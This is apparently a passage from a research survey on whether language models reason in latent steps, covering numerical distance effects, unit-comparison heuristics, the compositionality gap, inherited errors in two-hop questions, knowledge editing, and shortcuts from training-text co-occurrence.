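The models were still not fully consistent. In many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers, and then wrote numbers that supported it. In others, it recalled different numbers from those it gave when asked directly.

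One example shows why a contradiction can be misleading. Asked for elevations, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it wrote 1,482 m for Mount Davis and about 1,547 m for Grand Colombier, and correctly chose Mount Davis (the true elevations are 979 m and 1,534 m). The answer fits the numbers in the model's reasoning but counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the numbers the model gave earlier. In the no-CoT condition, there is no reasoning trace to show whether the model used different numbers for the comparison.

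### Accuracy at different distances

Russin and colleagues reported accuracy at different distances between recalled values. They tested 22 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered the populations of countries, US states and cities, the body mass of animals, and the surface area of countries. Each model judged whether a statement such as "Spain has a larger population than Belgium" was true. In the condition without chain of thought (no-CoT), the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" after a single forward pass.

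Researchers ranked seven entities by value. Models were more accurate on entities six places apart in the ranking than on neighbours in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and attribute. This is the most direct evidence so far that language models make more mistakes on close values when they must recall them.

The number of places between two entities in these rankings tracks the gap between their values fairly well. For every attribute except city population, the researchers chose entities so that each was larger than the one before by roughly the same ratio. Neighbouring countries in the ranking differed in population by a factor of about 1.6, and countries six places apart by a factor of about 18.

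The researchers chose the spacing after a pilot with Qwen3-32B, aiming for accuracy near chance on neighbours and near 100% on the most distant pairs. The steepness of that model's curve is therefore partly due to the design. However, the spacing could not have created an effect if accuracy did not depend on the gap, and the researchers did not tune it to the other 21 models.

A bigger weakness is that there were few distant pairs. Seven entities give six neighbouring pairs but only one pair six places apart, which in the main set of countries was Singapore and Mexico. Each combination's accuracy at that distance came from only two or four answers, so many of these results could be luck. The 110 combinations are also not independent, because all the models answered questions about the same entities. Four of the models were no better than chance overall. The researchers left out little-known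 countries and cities, but did not balance fame against size as Lehmann and colleagues did.

Russin and colleagues also let the models reason in writing and measured how many tokens the models needed to reach 90% of their best accuracy. The models needed fewer tokens for the most distant pairs than for neighbours in 61 of the 75 combinations where the researchers could estimate both. This resembles the distance effect in people's response times.

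A model might also pick the larger of two things correctly without having an accurate value for either. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven production models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties placed on various policy issues. The models correctly picked which of four parties placed the most emphasis on an issue 58.1% of the time, when the best fixed guess would have scored 22.2%. But they placed a single party at the right level of a four-level scale only 22.4% of the time, when always giving the same level would have scored 37.9%.

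Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order from texts that compare parties more often than they measure them. The models may still have had usable relative values that they could not match to the scale. When the researchers ranked the parties by the models' own placements, the top-ranked party was the correct one in 52.8% of 36 cases. Direct comparisons on the same questions were correct 60.0% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models answered in prose, so the test did not exclude chain-of-thought reasoning.

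No published test appears to report, by gap size, how accurately a frontier model recalls and compares two values without a chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* covers frontier models, but in its questions each fact is needed to find the next. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) does report accuracy by gap for Claude Opus 5.5, which was near chance when two candidates had similar property values and reached about 65% at the widest gaps. But the model had to judge the candidates' properties rather than recall known facts, and it ran at high reasoning effort.

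## Can a shortcut produce the same pattern?

A model can make more errors on close values without working out either value. The clearest evidence comes from questions that include all the necessary information, because researchers can then calculate the answer a given shortcut would produce.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A person deciding whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer would usually convert one length into the other's unit and compare 110 with 120. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki and colleagues asked whether language models do the same. They tested seven models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on lengths and masses in metric units, imperial units and mixtures of the two. The models had to reply immediately with the larger quantity.

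The researchers measured how close each pair was with a number they call the Quantity Margin:

QM = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂.

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numerals, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of the two units in a common base unit such as the metre, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m,

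QM = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.041 − 0.079 − 2 − 0 ≈ −0.04.

The margin is negative because 1.2 m is longer, and close to zero because the lengths are nearly equal. A margin of 1 would mean that the first quantity was ten times the second, and a margin of 0.2 would mean that it was about 1.6 times the second.

Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin into 18 bins of nearly equal size. Every model became less accurate as the margin approached zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, about 92% at 3 to 10 times, and between 75% and 79% when the ratio was below 1.6. A preference for the first or second position explains little of this. When the researchers swapped the order of the two quantities, Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity 93.9% of the time.

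This is the curve we would expect from a model that converts both quantities to one scale, with some error, and then compares them.

### How two rough cues can cancel

The same formula can be grouped differently:

QM = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

The first bracket compares the numerals and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral difference is about +1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so they almost cancel.

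Suppose a model compares two lengths by checking only which has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, without working out either length. For 5 m and 3 cm, both cues give the correct answer, 5 m. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first length has the larger numeral but the second has the larger unit, so the model has to guess or rely on whichever cue has more weight.

These conflicts are concentrated among pairs of similar length. The experiment used millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres, which all differ from one another by a factor of at least 10. If two lengths in different units are within a factor of 10 of each other, the one with the larger unit must therefore have the smaller numeral, so the two cues conflict. The cues agree more often when the lengths are further apart. A model that relied on these cues would therefore become less accurate as the margin approached zero,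 even if it never put the two lengths on one scale.

The two explanations differ in whether accuracy should depend on how much the two lengths differ. A model that used only the direction of each cue would be as accurate on 900 cm and 1.2 m as on 110 cm and 1.2 m, because the cues conflict in the same way. A model that converted the units would be more accurate on the first pair, because 900 cm is 7.5 times as long as 1.2 m. In the experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the lengths got closer, even among pairs within a factor of 10, so the models probably used some information about the size of the differences as well as their direction.

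### Predicting the model's preference

To find out which account fits better, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other, using the log-probabilities of the two. They then tried to predict this preference from different kinds of information, fitting a linear regression to 20,000 comparisons and testing it on 5,000 others. The results for metric lengths were:

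| Information used to predict the preference | Variance explained, all pairs | Variance explained, pairs within a factor of about 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The Quantity Margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each length on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The 2% figure understates how much the margin explains, because margins hardly vary among such close pairs and a straight line cannot capture a preference that switches abruptly at zero. When the researchers used a small neural network that could fit curves, the margin alone explained 36% of the variance among close pairs, while the numeral and unit differences explained 74%.

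The 76% is stronger evidence. If the model converted both lengths and its mistakes came from random noise in the conversion, knowing which numeral and which unit was larger would not help much in predicting its preference on close pairs. Part of the 76% may come from pairs in the same unit, where the larger numeral is the right answer. But the sign of the margin also gives the right answer, and even the flexible fit to the margin did far worse.

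The account works less well for mixtures of metric and imperial lengths. On close pairs, the directions of the two cues predicted preferences worse than a constant guess. One likely reason is that a yard is almost as long as a metre, so knowing which unit is larger does little to show which length is greater. Adding coarse information about the size of each difference raised the figure to 30%.

### Changing the cues inside the model

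Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states using Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for a part of the hidden state that behaves like a chosen variable. They ran the model on one question, then replaced the part for the numeral difference with the same part from a second question, and the part for the unit difference with the same part from a third. If the account is right, the model's answer should match the sum of the second question's numeral difference and the third question's unit difference.

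It did so in 89.1% of cases, averaged over three layers, where chance was 50%. The figure was 80.8% when the researchers instead looked for parts that represented each whole quantity on a common scale, and 77.7% with four separate parts, one for each numeral and each unit.

These results support the view that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units. They don't show that it uses only rough versions of the two differences, because the predicted answers came from the exact differences, which add up to the Quantity Margin. A model that computed both differences exactly and added them would always be right, and it would still take several steps even though it skipped unit conversion. The 80.8% is also well above chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in the same model.

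### Errors in digits

A model may also process a number one digit at a time. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums, each of seven numbers with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers differed from the correct total by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 in place of 833. A model that added noisy magnitudes should answer 831 or 834 more often. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong totals had only one wrong digit. GPT-4o's wrong answers on sums of 15 numbers were also mostly off by multiples of 10.

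The researchers then asked Llama to compare every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. Llama was therefore no more accurate when the numbers differed by hundreds than when they differed by less than ten, whereas a model comparing noisy magnitudes should have been much more accurate on the larger gaps.

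Levy and Geva recovered all of a number's digits from the model's hidden state 91% of the time by reading each digit separately, but less than 1% of the time by reading the number as a single value. When they edited one digit inside the model, they got exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, and they allow that the model may also represent the value in other ways.

If models make the same kind of error when they recall dates, the accuracy curve should have a different shape. Suppose a model recalls a birth year correctly 80% of the time, ten years too early 10% of the time, and ten years too late 10% of the time. It would order two people correctly 83% of the time at every gap from 1 to 9 years, and 99% of the time at gaps from 11 to 19. A graph that grouped the gaps by decade would show a distance effect, but a graph of gaps from 1 to 9 years would be flat. Since this model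 does recall two values and compare them, a flat curve over a narrow range of gaps is weak evidence against those steps.

### What a distance effect identifies

A distance effect shows that a model's answers depend on something that varies with the gap between the values being compared. That something might be the difference between two recalled values, the balance of several cues or the number of shared digits, so the effect alone doesn't identify the steps that led to the answer.

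Psychologists disagree about the same inference in people. The usual explanation for the numerical distance and size effects is that people compare noisy magnitudes on a mental number line. Another is that people associate each number with "small" or "large" and compare the strength of those associations. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, found that a network model without noisy magnitudes could describe the effects as well as the usual model.

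In *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017) devised a test to separate the two explanations by teaching people new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. In this set, 3 and 7 are four steps apart by value but only one step apart by association, because 3 is the smaller number in 60% of its comparisons and 7 in 40%, the same difference as between any other neighbours.

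In a group of 19 people, the associations explained 79% of the variance in response times, against 54% for the values. Both fitted error rates about equally well, but in a repeat with 32 people the values fitted them better. This is a problem for research on language models, which relies mainly on errors. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, still caution that the two kinds of model may make similar predictions.

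Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They followed language models through training as the models learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each stage, they predicted the model's choices from how often each entity had appeared in the training text, its position in the question, and the logarithm of the ratio between the true values. The choices depended mainly on frequency at first, then on position. In models that learned the task, including the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, the choices came to depend on the true values.

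Chan and colleagues call this last stage "the correct algorithm" and describe it as retrieving two values and comparing them. But the sign of the log ratio gives the correct answer, so this predictor would do well for any accurate model, including one that had memorised the answers. Their results do show that frequency and position alone don't explain the successful models' choices.

### Tests that separate the accounts

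Several tests can distinguish a model that recalls and compares two values from one that uses a shortcut.

| Test | Recalling and comparing predicts | A shortcut predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cue agree or conflict with the answer, at the same gap | Equal accuracy | Lower accuracy when the cue conflicts |
| Match pairs on fame | Accuracy still rises with the gap | No rise, if fame was the cause |
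| Ask many questions near the boundary | Errors depend on errors in the recalled values | Surface cues predict which answer the model gives |
| Compare the believed gap with the true gap | Choices follow the model's own values, even when these are wrong | Choices follow the cue, whatever values the model states |

**Conflicting cues.** Psychologists have used this test on two-digit numbers. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes experiments by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes in which people compared 42 with 57 faster and more accurately than 47 with 62. Both pairs differ by 15, but in the second pair the larger number has the smaller units digit. Huber, Bahnmueller and colleagues (2015), in *Testing a model of componential processing of multi-symbol numbers*, found the same with units of measurement. People took longer to compare 3 cm with 6 mm than 3 mm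 with 6 cm, and this kind of effect remained after controlling for the overall difference in length. Such interference shows that the parts affect the comparison, but people may still form the whole magnitude.

**Matching on fame.** Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of countries' areas and of how often the countries appeared in OLMo-2's training text. China appeared 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. So even if the more famous country is the larger one in half the pairs, fame could still produce a curve unless the difference in fame is about the same at small and large gaps in area. In the small models that Chan and colleagues trained, accuracy remained higher late in training when the correct country was the more frequent one.

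Reversing the question is an easy additional check. A model that always names the more famous country will name the same one whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller. At the earliest available stage of training, frequency was the main influence on OLMo-2 32B's choices in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value, although choosing by frequency usually gave the wrong answer.

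Pairs of close values are more informative than pairs of distant ones because, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, very rough estimates are enough to compare distant values correctly. But researchers have to examine which answers the model gets wrong as well as how many. Sasaki and colleagues could do this because they knew both numerals and both units. When the model has to recall the values, researchers can instead check whether fame or word associations predict its choices on close pairs.

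Comparing believed and true gaps is most informative when the model's own values are in the wrong order and the cues favour the right answer. The results are still correlational, because a cue can also bias the values the model states. Lehmann and colleagues suggest changing the numerical knowledge inside a model to see whether its comparisons change. If a researcher made a model place a composer's birth 20 years later, its answers should change for composers born between the old and new dates, and stay the same for those born well before or after.

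### When a model has only a vague sense of size

Some models might pass most of these tests without knowing any exact values. Suppose a model has no figure for the length of the Danube, only an impression that it is a long river. Let *S* be the strength of that impression for each river. The model's preference for river A over river B could be

preference = *S*(A) − *S*(B).

If *S* tends to be higher for longer rivers, the model's preference will usually be stronger when the rivers differ more in length, which is a distance effect. Matching the rivers on fame would not remove this effect. If the model uses the same impressions to estimate a river's length when asked, its stated lengths will also agree with its choices.

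The small models in the study by Chan and colleagues show how a shortcut could arise. These models, with 163 million parameters, did not learn to compare countries from natural text alone. They succeeded once sentences naming the larger of two countries made up at least 0.1% of their training data. Those sentences did not give the countries' areas, so a model could learn from them by giving each country a score for size, without storing its actual area. The models might also have memorised the pairs.

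Three kinds of question could help to show whether a model has more than a vague impression:

- **Near ties.** A model that recalls 86 and 88 can order radon and radium correctly. One that knows only that both have high atomic numbers has to guess.
- **A printed threshold.** Asking whether a river is longer than 1,000 km requires some link between the impression and a numerical scale. A score learned only from comparisons between rivers would not provide one.
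- **Equal ranks but unequal gaps.** Texas, California and Montana are the second, third and fourth largest US states. Texas is about 1.6 times the size of California, but California is only about 1.1 times the size of Montana. If the model knows only their order, the two comparisons should be about equally hard. If it has a sense of their areas, the first should be easier.

The third kind would need many such examples, preferably without the largest and smallest items. In the experiment with invented symbols, people were unusually quick on any pair that included 9, perhaps because they had learned that 9 always wins. Russin and colleagues mostly chose entities whose sizes were spaced at roughly equal ratios, so rank and size rose together and their comparisons cannot settle this point.

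Whether comparing two vague impressions counts as multi-step reasoning depends on what a step is. One view is that it does count, because the model has to supply information about both rivers that is not in the question, and its answer depends on both. A comparison does not have to be precise. A person who judges from memory that a horse is bigger than a sheep is also comparing rough sizes.

The other answer is that there may be no separate steps. Each river's name could raise or lower the probability of an answer through its own association with "long", and the model could add these effects together. A program that judges film reviews by adding up positive and negative words works similarly, and few people would call that multi-step reasoning. On this view, an impression of size counts as an intermediate result only if a later part of the computation uses it as one.

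The second answer is safer when the only evidence is a distance effect, because the formula above produces the effect whether or not the model first forms two impressions and then compares them. A harder question could provide better evidence, such as which of two rivers is closer in length to the Rhine. A model cannot answer this just by favouring the river more strongly associated with "long", because the right choice may be the longer river or the shorter one. It has to take account of how much each river's length differs from the Rhine's. If it succeeds across many reference rivers, and makes more errors when the two differences are nearly equal, simple addition of associations becomes a much less plausible explanation.

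## What errors appear when a model must chain one fact into another?

We can learn little from a wrong answer to a comparison by itself, because there is only one wrong option. A chained question allows many more wrong answers. A model that misses the Tesla question can name any of 117 other elements or reply with a number, and faults at different points in the chain should lead to different wrong answers.

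### Passing each hop but failing the chain

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the standard measure to Press and colleagues, who in 2022 asked the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed some questions even though they answered both hops correctly when asked separately. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose single hops it gets right:

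gap = 1 − P(two-hop answer correct | both hops correct).

Average accuracy on each hop gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses it for pairs of maths word problems in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. If a model has accuracy *S*₁ on the first problems and *S*₂ on the second, it should solve *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the pairs, provided that its successes are independent and it always passes the result on. For a model that knows the first hop 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the expected accuracy is

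0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the model answers only 45% of the two-hop questions correctly, it must often fail to pass the result of the first hop to the second.

Independence rarely holds exactly, since a model that knows one fact about a famous person tends to know others. That hardly matters in this example, because the model lacks the first hop for 10% of questions and the second for 20%. It therefore lacks at least one hop for at most 30% of questions and knows both for at least 70%, far more than 45%. The calculation is less useful when the model knows fewer of the facts. If it knew the hops 60% and 50% of the time, the expected accuracy under independence would be 30%, but it might know both for anywhere between 10% and 50% of questions.

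Checking both hops of every question avoids this problem. It also shows which right answers are suspicious. Suppose two models each answer 45 of 100 questions correctly:

| | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single hops correct | 72 | 45 | 36 |
| At least one single hop wrong | 28 | 0 | 9 |

Model A has a gap of 37.5% and model B a gap of 50%. Model B makes up the difference by correctly answering nine of the 28 questions where it got a hop wrong. A few of those nine answers may come from facts that it recalls under one wording but not another, but the rest point to a shortcut. The same shortcut probably helps with the other 72 questions. If it also works on 32% of those (the same rate as 9 in 28), model B has to combine the two facts on only about 26% of them to get half right.

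*Hopping Too Late* (2024) sorts questions in a similar way. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it counts the right answer, Yoko Ono, only if the model also names John Lennon as the performer, and it counts a wrong answer only if the model gets both hops right when asked about each separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. It fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was also smaller with written reasoning. It was 18% for o4-mini with up to 2,000 reasoning tokens and 49% for GPT-4o without them, though the two models differ in other ways.

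Comparing this gap between models requires some care, because it is measured only on questions whose individual hops the model answers correctly. A larger model recalls more obscure facts, which may be harder to combine, so its gap can be larger than it would be on the smaller model's questions.

The gap also includes any failure that follows two correct single answers, even when the cause is a fact the model does not know reliably. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) required models to answer each fact correctly under several wordings before counting a failure. This stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that the usual check would have let through and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

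Three models with equally stable knowledge still differed widely, failing 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts. Those questions asked which of two events came first, so they required comparing two facts rather than chaining one into the other. The 47% was 9 questions out of 19.

Grading also introduces errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used a language model to review apparent composition failures on maths problems. The reviewer attributed 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model tested, to the grading or the answer format. In some cases the answer was correct but the grading software could not read it.

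### Inherited errors

If a model believes that Tesla died at 85 and looks up the element with that number, it should answer astatine, element 85, and not radon. Testing for this takes three separate conversations, all without a chain of thought:

1. Ask how old Tesla was when he died.
2. Ask which element has the atomic number that the model just gave.
3. Ask the original two-hop question.

If the replies are 85, astatine and astatine, the model's mistake about Tesla's age has carried through to its final answer.

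An inherited error is stronger evidence of two-step reasoning than a correct answer is, because fewer processes produce it. A model that has memorised a pairing of Tesla with radon will answer radon even if it has his age wrong. Suppose a two-step model carries half of its first-hop mistakes into its final answer, while a model that skips the steps gives the same wrong element 2% of the time. Each inherited error then favours two-step reasoning by 25 to 1. A correct answer might favour it by only 1.5 to 1, if the two-step model is right 60% of the time and the memorising model 40%.

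The 2% could be too low for near misses, because a model with a vague association between Tesla and the elements around radon might output astatine without using any age. Francium, element 87, provides a check, since it is just as close to radon. A vague association should produce both elements about equally often, whereas a model that uses 85 as Tesla's age at death should produce astatine more often.

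The questions also have to meet three conditions. The wrong belief must be stable, because a model that guesses a different age each time has no consistent error to carry into the second hop. Each possible result of the first hop should lead to a different final answer. A question about the painter's country of birth fails this condition if the model credits an Italian painting to the wrong Italian artist, because the final answer will still be right. The model also has to make enough mistakes on the first hop, which means asking strong models about less famous people.

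Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, ran the three-conversation procedure on a large scale, though their aim was to predict which answers were right without knowing the correct ones. Twelve models answered two-step questions directly, then the first step alone, and then the second step with their own first answer filled in. On each of four datasets, models whose direct and two-step answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94.

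That correlation is weak evidence of inheritance. Two correct answers to the same question always agree, so accurate models will show more agreement however they reach their answers. Bottman and colleagues do not report how often the direct answer follows the mistake when the first answer is wrong, which is the informative case. Two of their datasets also supplied a passage with every question, so the models could read the facts instead of recalling them.

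Individual cases are hard to interpret, as an example from Llama 3.3 70B shows. The model correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to. When the question was split into steps, it correctly gave his birthplace as Sicyon, but it said Sicyon is part of "Corinthia", the surrounding region. The two answers disagree only because the question about what Sicyon is part of was vague. The direct answer may not have involved Sicyon at all, since almost any ancient Greek name would suggest Greek mythology.

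In another case, the model answered "Sixteenth episode" when asked which show "Steven the Sword Fighter" belongs to. It then gave different wrong answers to the direct and step-by-step versions. The direct answer showed no sign of the first error.

An earlier study of GPT-3 and GPT-4 models, *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023), found few arithmetic cases in which a wrong intermediate answer could carry through to the final one. When a model's answers to the full expression and the step-by-step version disagreed, it had calculated the inner part correctly 90% of the time. Questions about people's ages or birthplaces would probably be a better test of inherited errors, because models give consistently wrong answers to them more often than to small sums.

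### Stopping short

A model can also return the bridge entity as its final answer. For the Tesla question this would be "86", which is easy to spot because it is not an element. The error is more revealing when the bridge and the answer are the same type of thing, because the model then cannot use type to rule out the bridge.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 such chains. Together the models answered 119 of 120 single-hop questions correctly but only 35 of 60 two-hop questions. Their wrong answers typically named the bridge, for instance "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Yavuz also produced this error in most chains that a model had answered correctly, by copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first-hop question.

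A model might give a bridge answer by association alone, rather than by completing the first hop and stopping. *Hamlet* and Denmark, for example, often appear together. One way to check is to compare the bridge with another plausible wrong answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) did this with 568 chains of three people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold. Ignoring "spouse" gives Maria, Mozart's mother, and ignoring "mother" gives Constanze, his wife.

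When the researchers ranked these three candidates in Llama 2 7B, an older model, the right person came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4% and the other relative in 5.3%. The bridge came first eight times as often as the other relative, whereas the two should have been about equally common if the model simply lost one of the two relations at random. The researchers ranked only these three candidates, so the figures do not measure how often the model would have named someone else.

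Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou attribute the result to word order. When the model processes "mother", it has not yet reached "spouse", so its hidden state is the same as in a question about Mozart's mother. That state already favours Maria. In the failures, the late layers draw on this state and raise the probability of Leopold, but they raise Maria's more. By this account, the model may carry out part of the second step and still give the answer to the first.

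*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern with beliefs about beliefs. The study used stories in which people see or hear about different events, followed by questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is a fourth-order question because it names four people. Dropping names from the end gives shorter versions, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" The researchers wrote the stories so that a different event determines the answer to each version.

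Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered fourth-order questions with their reasoning modes off. In 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's, the model repeated the answer to a shorter version of the question.

These percentages are less striking than they look, because random errors would also often match the answer to a shorter version of the question. A fourth-order question has three shorter versions, and a story mentions only a limited number of places. The multiple-choice form of the test lists five wrong options from the story. If the shorter versions had three different answers, all among those five, a model choosing a wrong option at random would match one of them 60% of the time. The true chance rate is probably lower, because some shorter versions share an answer with each other or with the full question, but 50% may not be far above it.

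You and colleagues also tested which parts of the story the answers depended on. They blocked attention from the question and the answer to one paragraph at a time, then measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell, in nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely.

| Answers | Hidden paragraph | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
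| Correct | The one that settles the full question | 16.7 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Correct | One that settles a shorter version | 0.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Wrong, repeating a shorter version's answer | The one that settles that shorter version | 12.6 nats | 11.2 nats |
| Wrong, repeating a shorter version's answer | The one that settles the full question | 0.01 nats | 0.13 nats |

The wrong answers therefore depended on the evidence for a shorter question and hardly at all on the evidence for the full question. This is consistent with the model stopping short, but it does not fully rule out guessing. The paragraph that answers the shorter question will usually also name the place, so a model that picked the place at random would depend on the same paragraph.

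The results for correct answers are evidence against step-by-step reasoning. If the models worked out where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is before reaching the full answer, hiding the evidence for that shorter question should have disrupted their answers more. A nested-belief question also doesn't have to be solved like a factual chain. The researchers' own solver searches the story separately for each version of the question and never uses one answer to find the next. You et al. describe the errors as selecting evidence for the wrong perspective, which requires fewer assumptions than saying that a chain of reasoning stopped partway.

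The pattern of errors also changed with the number of people. On second-order questions, most errors gave the belief of the last person named. For example, asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, a model would answer with the place where Ben thinks it is. This error leaves out the first person named, unlike stopping short, which leaves out the last.

### Changed premises

The three patterns above depend on mistakes that a model happens to make. A researcher can instead change one of the facts and see whether the answer changes to match. If Tesla had died at 79, the answer would be gold, element 79. A model that relies on a memorised pairing should still output radon.

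The simplest way is to state the new fact in the prompt, but this removes a step, because a model given the number 79 only has to look up one element. A better prompt would state that Tesla died ten years younger than he really did. The model would then have to recall 86, subtract 10 and look up element 76, osmium. A correct answer would be good evidence that the model did steps it didn't write out, although a wrong answer could come from the added subtraction.

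Results from prompts that supply every fact vary widely. In *Composition Collapse*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given invented facts about families, places and numbers, and it failed 32 of the 36 questions whose parts it had answered correctly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the much stronger Opus 4.5 was given a table of possible values for each hop, and it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly when the prompt repeated the material. Opus 4.5 could do this by matching strings between tables, so its score shows that it can pass results along a chain, but not that it can chain facts it has to recall.

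Knowledge editing can change a fact the model recalls without stating the new fact in the prompt. ROME, a widely used method, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model recalls a new fact about a chosen subject. A researcher could use it to make a model say that Tesla died at 79, check that the model gives this age when asked directly, and then ask the unchanged two-hop question.

*CaKE* (2025) reports that edits to particular layers correct a single fact but often don't correct the answers to multi-hop questions that depend on it. With ROME, editing the second fact in a chain worked less well than editing the first. The likely reason is that when the model identifies the bridge entity only after the edited layer, it looks up the second fact in later layers, which still hold the old version.

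*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives an example in which a model is edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. To conclude that the world's tallest building is in Spain, the model must first retrieve the Burj Khalifa and then find the edited fact in a later layer. The proposed remedy is to write the same edit into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that at least one copy is where the model can use it. With more copies, the edit worked on more two-hop questions.

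Failure to follow an edit is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on memorised answers, because the model may chain facts but miss the edited copy. Comparing edits to the two hops is more informative. A memorised answer to the whole question should survive both kinds of edit equally well, but a model that looks up one fact after another should be more sensitive to an early-layer edit of the first fact.

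Balesni and colleagues found that models could not combine two invented facts learned separately through fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Even when the answer changes, the edit may have supplied it directly. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports that an edited fact already contains the final answer in 1,852 of the roughly 3,000 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K, a benchmark of cases with altered facts. The Burj Khalifa example has this flaw. A model could answer "Spain" because the edit made Spain more prominent, without identifying the tallest building.

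Editing the first hop solves this problem. If a researcher changes Tesla's age to 79, the word "gold" appears nowhere in the edit, so the model can reach it only through its existing knowledge that gold has atomic number 79. Trying several ages would make the test stronger, since the answer should be gold for 79, mercury for 80 and lead for 82, while answers about other people's ages should not change.

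## How can a test rule out memorised answers and guesses?

Editing a model's knowledge is one way to avoid memorised answers. Most tests use true facts, though, so a model may have read the answer to the whole question or be able to guess it. Researchers can remove the questions that a model could answer without the intermediate step, or invent facts that no training text contains.

### How training text gives answers away

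*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model could skip the steps when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that Johansson was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many documents contain both her name and "United States", so a model could link the two without recalling her year of birth. The United States is also a common answer to questions about countries, so a model might give it whoever the question was about.

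The same problem affects Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public corpus of training text, for documents containing both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A model may not have used such a document, but when one exists, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model took two steps.

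### Removing questions that allow a shortcut

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, in which they tried to close off both routes:

1. They took pairs of well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing, such as a person's year of birth and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They left out chains whose ends have another obvious link, as Johansson and the United States do, and chains whose wording gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does.
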